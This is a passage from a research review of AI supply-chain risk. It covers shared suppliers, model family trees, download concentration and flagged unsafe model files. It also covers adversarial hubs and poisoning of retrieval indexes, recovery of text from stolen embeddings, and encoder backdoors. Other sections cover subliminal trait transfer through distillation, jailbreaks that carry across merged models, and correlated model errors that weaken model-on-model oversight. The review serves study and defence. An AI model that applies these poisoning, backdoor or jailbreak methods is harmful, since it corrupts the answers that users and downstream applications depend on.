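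A documented link also doesn't show how much the customer depends on the supplier or whether it could switch to another one quickly. The map's arrows can also leave out intermediaries. One runs directly from OpenAI to ByteDance, for example, with a note that ByteDance gets the models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. An attacker in Microsoft's position could alter what ByteDance receives. The map is more useful for finding shared suppliers that few people would think of. By mid-2025 Scale AI, which prepares training data, had worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a problem there could have affected four competitors at once.

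### Software packages

Links between packages are more reliable than links taken from press coverage, because developers list each package's dependencies in a file. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) identifies 28,704 dependencies among 13,486 packages for work with language models from the public Python and JavaScript registries. A quarter of the packages have no link to any other in the set. In contrast, 1,891 packages directly use the package for calling OpenAI's models, and about 2,485 depend on it directly or indirectly.

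The researchers then followed 180 known vulnerabilities from package to package. On average, a vulnerability affected 8 packages at the first step, 142 at the second and 238 at the third. The medians were only 3, 5 and 31, so a few vulnerabilities in hubs account for most of the affected packages. One of them, a 2023 flaw in *transformers*, a widely used package for running models, affected 1,336 packages downstream. Hu and colleagues point out that these figures are upper limits, because a program is at risk only if it calls the faulty function.

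They also found 454 "bridges", which are packages with few links but high betweenness. One, *language-model-toolkit*, has only two links but lies on a great many shortest paths, including paths between the group of packages around OpenAI's package and the group around *pandas*, a popular tool for handling data. But if it depends on both its neighbours and neither depends on it, a flaw in one group can't spread through it to the other.

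### Families of models

*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) notes that the parts of a language-model supply chain combine in more ways than those of ordinary software. Package files don't record how models descend from one another. The best public record is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, because publishers there can label a model with the one it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels to draw family trees among 1.86 million models.

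The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members. The original model has 18 direct descendants, of which 5 are fine-tuned and 13 are quantized, which means they store the same parameters less precisely to run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, but the tree still spans five generations. Most trees are similarly wide and shallow. The collection has 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child and only 40,922 chains from a grandparent to a grandchild, although a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. Short chains make containment harder, because each further round of training is another chance for an inherited flaw to fade.

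As models are derived from other models, warnings may disappear faster than the flaws they describe. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description page is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 percent of derived models have pages whose wording suggests automatic generation. A user who reads only the child's page could miss a problem described on the parent's.

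The trees include only declared relationships, and only about one model in ten is listed as fine-tuned from another. Two Qwen models of different sizes count as unrelated, even though the same company made both and a fault in its training data might affect both. The trees also leave out distillation from closed models, which Hugging Face doesn't host.

### Downloads and repackagers

A model with few descendants may still have millions of users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads. Their share then fell steeply as downloads shifted to independent developers and online communities. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, this time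 around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which had 14 percent of downloads of models less than a year old.

Downloads look more concentrated in counts that include older models. According to a late 2025 blog post on Hugging Face, the 50 most downloaded publishers accounted for 80 percent of all downloads. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the company's review of January to August 2026 found that 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads.

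A large share of downloads now goes through repackagers, groups that convert other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently. Three of them (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues credited such downloads to the repackager in some analyses and to the original developer in the rest. Both methods are valid for measuring how far a compromise could spread, because an attacker could corrupt the copy by taking over either party. Repackagers are also attractive targets because they handle models from many developers. None of the three appears in Cen and colleagues' lists of leading organisations, which depend on press coverage.

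### How concentrated the use of embedding models is

To measure popularity, Longpre and colleagues counted a download in most of their rankings only if the model was less than a year old. They explain that automatic processes keep fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. Those downloads still matter when measuring exposure, since a tampered file can do harm whether a person or a script requested it. The rule also hides some of the most important shared components, because the leading embedding models are old and small.

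The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model from 2021 that is tiny by current standards, with about 23 million parameters. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that it had 255.4 million downloads in a snapshot from July 9, or 9.1 percent of the total for the 3,000 most downloaded models. The top ten models together had 24.8 percent of that total. Hugging Face's *Models*, an undated list of embedding models, gives it 155 million downloads, about 40 times as many as nomic-embed-text-v1.5, another well-known model on the list.

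These figures exclude applications that rent an embedding model, because they don't download anything. OpenRouter, a gateway that many developers use, publishes shares of the requests it handles. In the week beginning October 26, 2026, OpenAI received 48.3 percent of the embedding requests, and the top three model developers together received 86 percent. By the calculation used above for companies, the requests were as concentrated as if about three developers had equal shares.

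Neither source comes close to a full count of model use. Downloads are a poor measure because one company may download the same file thousands of times a day, while another downloads it once and uses it on a billion documents. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's figures for their own study and found its user base and choice of models too limited. Neither source includes the most useful number, which would be the share of document indexes built with each embedding model. Still, both suggest that a few embedding models serve a large part of the field. Replacing one is slow, because every index built with it needs rebuilding.

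### Where flagged models end up

The maps so far show where damage could go, while *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines where models known to be dangerous had already gone. Protect AI, a security company that scans files on Hugging Face, had flagged 16,977 models by January 2026. Some had hidden changes to their design, and others could run unwanted code when a program loaded or used them. The researchers searched for the exact names of these models in public code on GitHub, in Hugging Face's records of which models were built from which others, and in Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

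The researchers found 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22 percent, in at least one code repository. The flagged model with the most mentions (976) is a dummy that Hugging Face made for testing software. The most widely used real model was a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

| Where the names turned up | All flagged models | The sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
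| Public code | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories | 594 places in 449 repositories |
| Packages | 185 packages from 111 repositories | Container images from 5 repositories |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 419 | 24 |
| Web applications (Spaces) | 1,239 | 82 |

The classifier had more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its file uses pickle, a Python format that can contain commands that run when the file is opened. One of the 449 repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office tasks, whose plug-in for Hugging Face names the classifier. The project also publishes container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) made from the same code, so people who install one receive the reference without having chosen the model. The classifier's 24 descendants have had 11,925 downloads. Only four have switched to a safer file format. The scanner flagged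 several of the others but had not examined most of them.

A model's name in a program's code doesn't prove that the program loads the model, and a flag from an automatic scanner may be wrong. To look for more direct evidence, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files that were not software tests. In the frameworks they studied most closely, they found 553 places where the code would load a flagged model in the way that the flag warns about. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of where the model came from. The researchers didn't run the programs, and they don't report that anyone exploited them. The counts could also be too low because they exclude private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running.

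Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that programs written with different tools, such as Keras, TensorFlow and Diffusers, often fetch their models through the same Hugging Face download function. This makes Hugging Face look like a chokepoint for open models, although it ranks only twelfth by degree on Cen and colleagues' map. Its SpringRank score for models is close to zero because it receives models from some organisations and passes them on to others. A safer default in the shared download function would protect the users of many tools at once.

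## Experiments on shared embeddings and document indexes

Researchers have tested what an attacker can do with a shared embedding model or document index, mostly by planting one image or passage and counting how often searches return it.

### Nearest neighbours and hubness

Retrieval systems usually measure how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, this means multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the products. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose an insurer's index holds one passage about floods, one about theft, and one that an attacker has planted.

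| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to a flood question (1, 0, 0) | Similarity to a theft question (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood rules | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Theft rules | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Planted passage | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The third number represents features that passages have and questions lack, such as formal wording, and it keeps the genuine passages some distance from the questions they answer. The planted passage lies between the two questions and ranks first for both, even if it answers neither.

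This also happens by accident in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Some items are among the nearest neighbours of very many queries, while others almost never are. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) credits Radovanović and others with first defining this effect, which is called hubness.

A hub in this sense is an item that lies close to many queries, not a component with many links in a dependency graph. But a hub of the first kind can become one of the second kind when many applications read the same index. In the earlier example, five applications read one index, so every passage in it has a path to all five. An ordinary passage matches few questions, so the applications rarely use it. If a planted passage is retrieved for a fifth of all questions, and each application receives 1,000 questions a day, the five applications together send that passage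 to a language model 1,000 times a day.

### One image for most queries

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, first showed that an attacker can deliberately create such a hub in a modern system that searches across text, images and sound. Their main test used 25,000 captions as queries to search a collection of 5,000 photographs. They averaged the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen captions, then slightly altered the pixels of an arbitrary photograph until its embedding lay near that average. With the ImageBind encoder, the altered photograph was the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

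The attack worked because ImageBind places text and images in separate regions of the embedding space, so a caption and its matching photograph have an average similarity of only 0.311. The altered photograph had an average similarity of 0.392 to captions in general, so it was typically closer to a caption than the matching photograph was.

The attack's effect depends on how many results an application uses. The right photograph came first for 48.4 percent of captions before the attack and 10.9 percent after it. But it was in the top ten almost as often (81.0 percent before, 79.8 percent after), because the hub takes up only one place. A language model that reads ten results would usually still get the right one, along with whatever the attacker planted.

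The attack was weaker when the queries were also images. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for 5.5 percent of queries, though it ranked in the top ten for 87.7 percent. Against a sample image-search application from Pinecone, a vector database company, the hub ranked first for 7.5 percent of queries and in the top five for 31.7 percent.

In the main test, the attacker knew the encoder's parameters, had a sample of real queries and could add one item, the hub, to the collection, but did not need to know what else it contained. When the sample queries came from a set of video captions instead, the hub still ranked first for 35.8 percent of the 25,000 test captions. When they came from descriptions in a bird dataset, it ranked first for 4.8 percent.

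To find out whether a hub carries over to other encoders, the researchers built hubs with three encoders and tried them on a fourth.

| Target encoder | Hub came first |
|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% |

ImageBind reuses OpenCLIP-ViT's image encoder, so a hub made for one works on the other. Neither encoder had been corrupted; that would be a different attack, in which models built from the encoder inherit its flaw. The hub failed almost completely on a model with a different architecture. An attacker with no related model could build a hub by sending the target up to 100,000 trial queries, but hubs made this way ranked first for at most 5 percent of captions. Variety among encoders is therefore the obstacle to a widespread attack, but download figures for embedding models suggest that there isn't much variety.

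Search engineers already had remedies for natural hubness. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested one called query-bank normalisation, which keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that matches too many of them. With this remedy, the general hub no longer came first for any caption. The researchers then sorted the captions by meaning into 1,000 groups of about 25 and made hubs that each targeted one group. Such a hub came first for every caption in its group without the remedy, and still came first for 95.3 percent with it. A bank of typical queries contains few about any one subject, so an item that dominates only that subject doesn't look unusual.

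The remedy limited the spread of these hubs, reducing the share of unrelated captions for which a hub aimed at one group came first from 8.6 percent to 0.1 percent. This would still be of little help if the targeted subject were a particular medicine. The full remedy also requires a lot of computation, because the operator has to repeat the calculation whenever the collection changes. With a version that requires less computation, the general hub reached the top ten for 45.2 percent of captions.

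### Searching for planted hubs

Habler and colleagues, several of them from the network company Cisco, built an open-source scanner for this purpose. It runs thousands of sample queries against an index, counts how often each item comes up and compares that count with the median. It also checks whether an item comes up for unrelated subjects, and whether it still comes up when the queries change slightly. The scanner then ranks the items by how suspicious they look, and a person inspects the top of the list.

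In two collections of about 5,000 images, each with ten planted hubs, the scanner ranked nine of the planted hubs among the ten most suspicious items. The top twenty included all ten, so half of those alerts were false. The scanner did worse with hubs aimed at one subject, ranking none of them in the top ten in a test with ten such hubs and 15 harmless general ones. It found them all when the researchers limited the sample queries to the right subject. An operator who doesn't know which subject an attacker has chosen would have to scan each subject separately.

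Habler and colleagues also ran the scanner on a million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of real web text with no planted hubs. No passage scored above 10, whereas the hubs planted in the earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17, so an alarm set to go off above 10 would have raised no false alarms. The comparison is encouraging but indirect, because the planted hubs came from different, far smaller collections. The scanner also became less accurate once planted items made up more than a few percent of a collection, and the researchers have not yet tested it against attackers who know how it works.

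Scanning leaves a new item unchecked until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, close this gap by checking each document before it enters the index. Their gate counts how many of 5,571 sample queries would have the new document in their top ten results, and holds it for review if the count exceeds about four. The check adds about 3 percent to indexing time. At the main test setting, it caught every planted hub while stopping about 1 percent of ordinary documents. When the attacker had to produce actual text rather than an ideal embedding, it caught 91 percent on average. But it also stopped 86 percent of natural hubs, because the count can't distinguish a harmless hub from a planted one. A reviewer has to decide those cases by looking at where the document came from.

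Pathak and Sharma found that checking subject by subject added nothing, which seems to contradict Habler and colleagues. Pathak and Sharma suggest that separate checks help only where subjects are isolated from one another in the embedding space. In most of the text encoders they tried, a document that dominated one subject also stood out overall. The two studies also used different rules for flagging items. Habler and colleagues' subject-specific hubs scored higher than nearly all normal items and were missed only because harmless hubs had filled a fixed-length list, a problem that a fixed threshold avoids.

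### Corrupted text aimed at one question

Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured only which items a search returned. To change a language model's answer, a planted passage must be returned by the search and also alter what the model generates. It is hard to write one passage that does this for thousands of unrelated questions, so most research on corrupted text targets one question at a time. A passage written for one question isn't a hub, and the gate described above isn't designed to stop it. In a shared index, it can still affect every application whose users ask that question.

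Later experiments followed the approach of *PoisonedRAG* (2024). *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that in *PoisonedRAG* as few as five crafted documents in a very large collection could force a false answer, even when the model could otherwise answer correctly. *DenialRAG* (2026) reports that a single document can be enough.

These attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the question. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), PoisonedRAG's published code starts every planted passage with the exact target question, which is why the passage matches the question so closely. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) found that PoisonedRAG loses much of its effect when the attacker can't see the question. Real users also phrase the same question in many ways.

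An attack's success also depends on what else is in the index. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on standard sets of questions, then repeated them after adding more passages with the correct answers. On one set, Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62 percent to 11 percent with a medium number of extra passages and 3 percent with a large number. A newer attack called CorruptRAG-AK remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88 percent to 50 percent and then 20 percent. Without the extra passages, a search usually found only one correct passage, which left most of the five places in the model's context open to planted text.

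The size of a collection alone gives much less protection. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack tested on collections of 100,000 to 21 million passages. Planted text ranked in the top ten for 86.4 percent of questions in the smallest collection and 74.2 percent in the largest. Together, the two results suggest that a question is safest when many independent passages answer it and most exposed when it has a single source, as most questions about one company's own rules do.

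### What a shared embedding space gives away

An attacker who can't write to an index may still be able to recover text from a stolen copy. Many companies have assumed that embeddings are safe to store because nobody could turn them back into text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested that assumption on two commercial embedding models and an open one. They trained a program on pairs of texts and embeddings, which anyone can collect by paying for the commercial service. The program guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the guess up to five times.

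With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the program recovered 47.4 percent of short health-related prompts and 24.5 percent of general prompts exactly, apart from capital letters and spaces at the ends. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, and the health prompts may have been easy because so many begin the same way, so the result doesn't carry over to medical records. Training took about 61 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker has to train the program only once per embedding model and can then use it on every stolen index built with that model.

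Keeping the model's identity secret offers only partial protection. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed how to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one without any text that both models have embedded. Their method, vec2vec, relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns. It trains a translator to meet three conditions:

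- the translated embeddings must be hard to tell apart from the known model's own
- translating there and back must return the starting point
- items must keep their distances from one another.

When embeddings were translated from one text model to another, their average similarity to the correct embeddings was as high as 0.92. In batches of 8,192 texts, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one at least 82 percent of the time. The researchers then applied an existing text-recovery tool to translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the output revealed information from 80 percent of the emails. The tool recovered fragments such as names, dates and subjects, not whole messages.

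The method needs many stolen embeddings. It worked almost as well with 50,000 as with a million, but with 10,000 it found the right match only 1 percent of the time. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. Translation to and from CLIP, a model for images and text, was much weaker, and for medical records some pairs of models produced only 1 percent correct matches. The experiments tested only reading information from embeddings, not planting items. To plant an item, an attacker needs a real text or image that the target's own encoder puts in the right place, and the poor transfer between unrelated encoders shows that this is still hard.

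### Write access, re-ranking and models that doubt

All the planting experiments assume that the attacker can add something to the index. This is realistic for an index filled from public web pages or customers' uploads, and sometimes for one filled from a company's own files. Habler and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Noma in which one shared Google document with hidden instructions made Google's Gemini search leak private emails and documents. Where only a few employees can add documents, an attacker first has to take over an account, and the success rates above do not include that step. Strict rules about sources can also exclude honest ones. Pathak and Sharma calculate that an operator who rejects every untrusted source would need to have already approved 99 percent of the honest ones to keep wrongful rejections to 1 percent.

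The simplest tests also leave out steps that many real systems use. These systems split documents into chunks before embedding them, and a second model, called a re-ranker, reads each retrieved chunk alongside the question and reorders the results. *Confundo* (2026) notes that earlier attacks worked only when documents were too short to be split. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG with GPT-4o answering Natural Questions. It succeeded 88 percent of the time in a simple system, but 13 percent of the time in one with chunking and re-ranking. An attack they designed for the whole pipeline succeeded 92 percent of the time. The older attacks failed because they weren't built for such systems, so chunking and re-ranking can't be relied on as defences.

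Last, the model's answer may not follow the retrieved text. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that when all the retrieved text was misleading, it overrode GPT-4o and Llama 3.1's existing knowledge about 56 percent of the time, and that both models became more confident.

It is also difficult to measure whether a model doubts a false answer. Many studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the model rejects it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, re-examined 100 questions with one planted passage each. The false answer appeared in 60 replies both with no defence and with TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and has the model resolve conflicts between them. But when a second model judged which replies endorsed the false answer, it counted 35 without the defence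 and 11 with it. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised this second count to 61.

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the choice of model makes a large difference. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found all ten language models they tested vulnerable, but a Claude model resisted planted text much better than the rest. They also tested designs that answer from each document separately and combine the answers, which reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62 to 31 percent. Another system they tested, FLARE, searches only when needed and so reads less planted text.

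## Shared foundation models, inherited flaws and correlated failure

Products built on one foundation model can fail together for two reasons. An attacker may have planted a flaw in the base model, which the models derived from it inherit. Even without a planted flaw, the models may fail on the same inputs because they had similar training data, the same teacher model or the same starting parameters. People often cite evidence for one as evidence for the other, but the remedies differ. Someone can find and repair the source of a planted flaw, while a shared weakness may have no single source to repair.

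### Backdoors in a base model

The best-studied planted flaw is the backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. Early research looked at encoders (embedding models). A customer trains a small classifier on the encoder's embeddings, for example to recognise road signs. In an attack called BadEncoder, the attacker slightly changes the encoder's parameters so that any image with the trigger gets an embedding close to those of one target class. The classifier inherits the backdoor even if the customer's data and training are clean, because the embeddings are its only input.

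Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024), in *Mudjacking*, ran BadEncoder on six combinations of training data and customer task. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen label between 97 and 100 percent of the time. They then tried to repair the encoder at the source. In their scheme, a customer who notices a misclassified image sends it to the encoder's provider, along with an image of the same class that the classifier got right. The provider covers parts of the bad image one at a time to find the part that pushes the two embeddings furthest from each other, and treats that part as the trigger. The provider then adjusts the encoder's parameters with three aims:

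- the two reported images should get similar embeddings
- ordinary images should keep roughly the embeddings they had
- adding the suspected trigger to any other image should hardly change its embedding.

In the main test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8 percent to 2.4 percent, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 76.5 percent. Much of the drop came from the third aim. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reported pair corrected the reported image, but the trigger still worked on 41 percent of other images. On text encoders, the success rate after repair was still 17 to 24 percent, but those tasks had only two classes, and the classifiers made mistakes about that often anyway.

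Liu and colleagues also found that a customer can't solve the problem alone by patching the classifier, because the embeddings it receives are already corrupted. Sharing a supplier helps here, since one repair can protect every customer who calls the encoder as a service. But the repair starts only when somebody notices a suspicious mistake, and customers may have to retrain their classifiers because the repair changes the embeddings. Customers who downloaded the encoder keep the backdoor until they replace their copy. The scheme also assumes that reports are honest, and Liu and colleagues left open whether a malicious customer could damage the encoder by sending a false one.

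More recent systems often connect an encoder to a language model instead of a small classifier. *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (2025) examines systems of this kind that take speech as input. Across four speech encoders and tasks including transcription and emotion recognition, the attacks succeeded 91 to 99 percent of the time. The paper also examines each stage of the pipeline separately to find where backdoors take hold, and reports that fine-tuning can reduce the danger from a poisoned encoder.

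### Traits that pass through distillation and merging

Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs rather than copying its parameters, but it can still pass on hidden flaws, even if the developer checks those outputs first. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything else and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before. A model that earlier training had made harmful also passed on some of its harmful behaviour through numbers, even though the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

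The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, or from models with closely matching starting parameters, and mostly disappeared otherwise. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, can't move the student away from the teacher. Learning to write the same numbers therefore pulls the student towards the teacher in other respects.

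The risk in a pipeline is therefore greatest within a model family. If a company uses one adapted copy of a base model to write training data for another, it could pass on a flaw that no inspection of the data would reveal. Distilling from an unrelated model carries much less of this risk, although the new model can still pick up anything visible in the outputs.

A family of models built from the same base can also share weaknesses that nobody planted. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, on models made by merging fine-tuned copies of one base. A jailbreak developed for one family succeeded, on average, 61 to 89 percent of the time (depending on the base) against merged models from that family that the researchers had not used to develop it. Without the jailbreak, the merged models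 refused the same requests, and the copies that went into them had kept their safety training. The jailbreaks were much less effective against merged models with a different base.

That pattern suggests that the weakness comes from the common base, and it means that checking each component of a merged model for safety isn't enough. The six bases were fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

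### Counting the attacks that break a whole group

Tests of a single model don't show how many models an attacker can break at once. When Geer and colleagues warned about the Windows monoculture in 2003, they had no number for it either. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose one. The systemic adversarial robustness of a pool of models is

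(the fewest distinct attacks that together break at least a chosen share of the pool) / (the number of models in the pool).

An attack here is one altered input, and a model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. If no set of attacks can break the chosen share, the score is 1. Take three models, A, B and C, each of which some attack can break:

| What the available attacks can do | Attacks needed to break all three | Score | Attacks needed to break two | Score |
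|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack breaks A, B and C | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| One breaks A and B, another breaks C | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Each attack breaks one model only | 3 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.67 |

An evaluator who tested the models separately would find in every row that all three can be broken. A low score means an attacker can reuse work.

Finding the true minimum number of attacks is usually impractical, so the researchers estimate it step by step. They search for an input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. The resulting count can be too high for two reasons. The search may miss an attack that exists, and starting with the attack that breaks the most models doesn't always give the smallest count. Suppose one attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3 and another breaks 4, 5 and 6, so two are enough. If a third attack breaks models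 2, 3, 4 and 5, the procedure picks that one first and then needs two more for models 1 and 6. The researchers prove that for six models, if the search always finds the attack that breaks the most, the count is at most 2.8 times the true minimum. Nobody can give a similar limit for the error from attacks that the search misses.

They began with small classifiers of handwritten digits, where they could control everything. Pools with more varied designs and training took more attacks to break. When they trained 20 varied classifiers on labels from a common teacher, the number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of the pool fell substantially, with no noticeable change in how easy each classifier was to break by itself. Unlike the result of the owl experiment, this effect did not require a common starting point, presumably because the classifiers were learning the teacher's judgements about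 digits directly and not some unrelated trait.

The main experiments used two pools of open language models. One had six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and the other had eight models from five developers. The researchers measured each pool in its original form, after distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and after further distillation on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. The figures are averages over a set of harmful requests.

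| Pool and target | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models: attacks to break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models: attacks to break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models: attacks to break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models: attacks to break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

By the end, a single attack was nearly always enough to break half of the six-model pool. Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the damage in the larger pool and Opus caused most of it in the smaller one, so neither was more dangerous in both.

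A pool can also need fewer attacks because each model has become weaker, even if the models have no more in common than before. A third pool, of ten small models, helps separate these explanations. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the pool's systemic robustness at 85 percent coverage fell by 15.0 percent, while the average robustness of the individual models fell by only 5.3 percent. The systemic measure also dropped earlier in training. These results suggest that the models came to share more weaknesses, in addition to becoming individually easier to break.

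I would put more weight on the direction of these results than on their size.

The six-model pool started as base models without safety training, so its figures are weak evidence about products whose makers have trained them to refuse. The Opus step always followed the DeepSeek step, and the paper gives the version of Opus as 4.5 in some places and 4.6 in others. The attackers in these tests could also inspect the models' internal calculations, which outsiders can't do with a closed commercial model. It would also be useful to test a pool in which each model learns from a different teacher. If that pool's score fell just as far, the extra training would be the cause, rather than the common teacher.

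### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Models can also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled this risk mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two employers hire one candidate each, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. Under some conditions, each employer does best by choosing the shared algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own. Two independent rankings contain more information than one, and the employers lose that extra information when they both switch to the shared algorithm.

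The argument depends on how independent real models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

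On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer and sharing an underlying design each raised agreement by about seven percentage points. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, so a dependency graph would show them as unrelated.

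Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which adjusts for each model's accuracy and its confidence in each answer. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates models less accurate than itself. In a pipeline where one model checks another's work, the checker will therefore tend to miss the errors they share.

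If developers' names are a poor guide to independence, operators need another way to choose models that fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests a method based on how models write. The researchers took 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models' answers compress much better together than apart, the models probably build text in similar ways. The researchers removed the part of this similarity that came only from how often each character appeared, then checked whether the rest predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

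Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared modestly fewer mistakes, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests but statistically clear on only four. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Comparing how models write could therefore help someone choose between candidates, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

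Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. This is possible when the failures come from chance events during training, such as the random starting point, because another run may avoid them, but not when they come from a gap in the data. If one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare type, a dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of containing none of that type, and a dataset of 5,000 cases has a 0.7 percent chance. When the type is missing, every model trained on the dataset may fail on it, however many times the developer repeats the training. The same reasoning suggests that separate companies will share blind spots if they train on much the same public text.

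None of this proves that an attack on one model will work on another. Answering an exam question wrongly is a different failure from complying with a jailbreak, and only experiments with actual attacks, such as those on pools of models, measure jailbreak failures directly. Correlated mistakes matter more for accidents, and for attackers who can choose which questions a system receives.

### Does the correlation depend on the baseline?

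Claiming that models agree too often requires deciding how often they should agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the claim depends on that decision. This criticism comes from within the field, which Raghavan helped start with the 2021 paper, and Nikhil Garg also worked on the study with Kim.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model has a 90 percent chance of getting an easy question right and a 10 percent chance with a hard one, and they have nothing else in common. Each is right half the time overall. They will both be wrong on about 41 questions, nearly all of them hard, compared with the 25 expected from their overall accuracy alone. The excess can look like an effect of monoculture, but it comes entirely from the differences in question difficulty.

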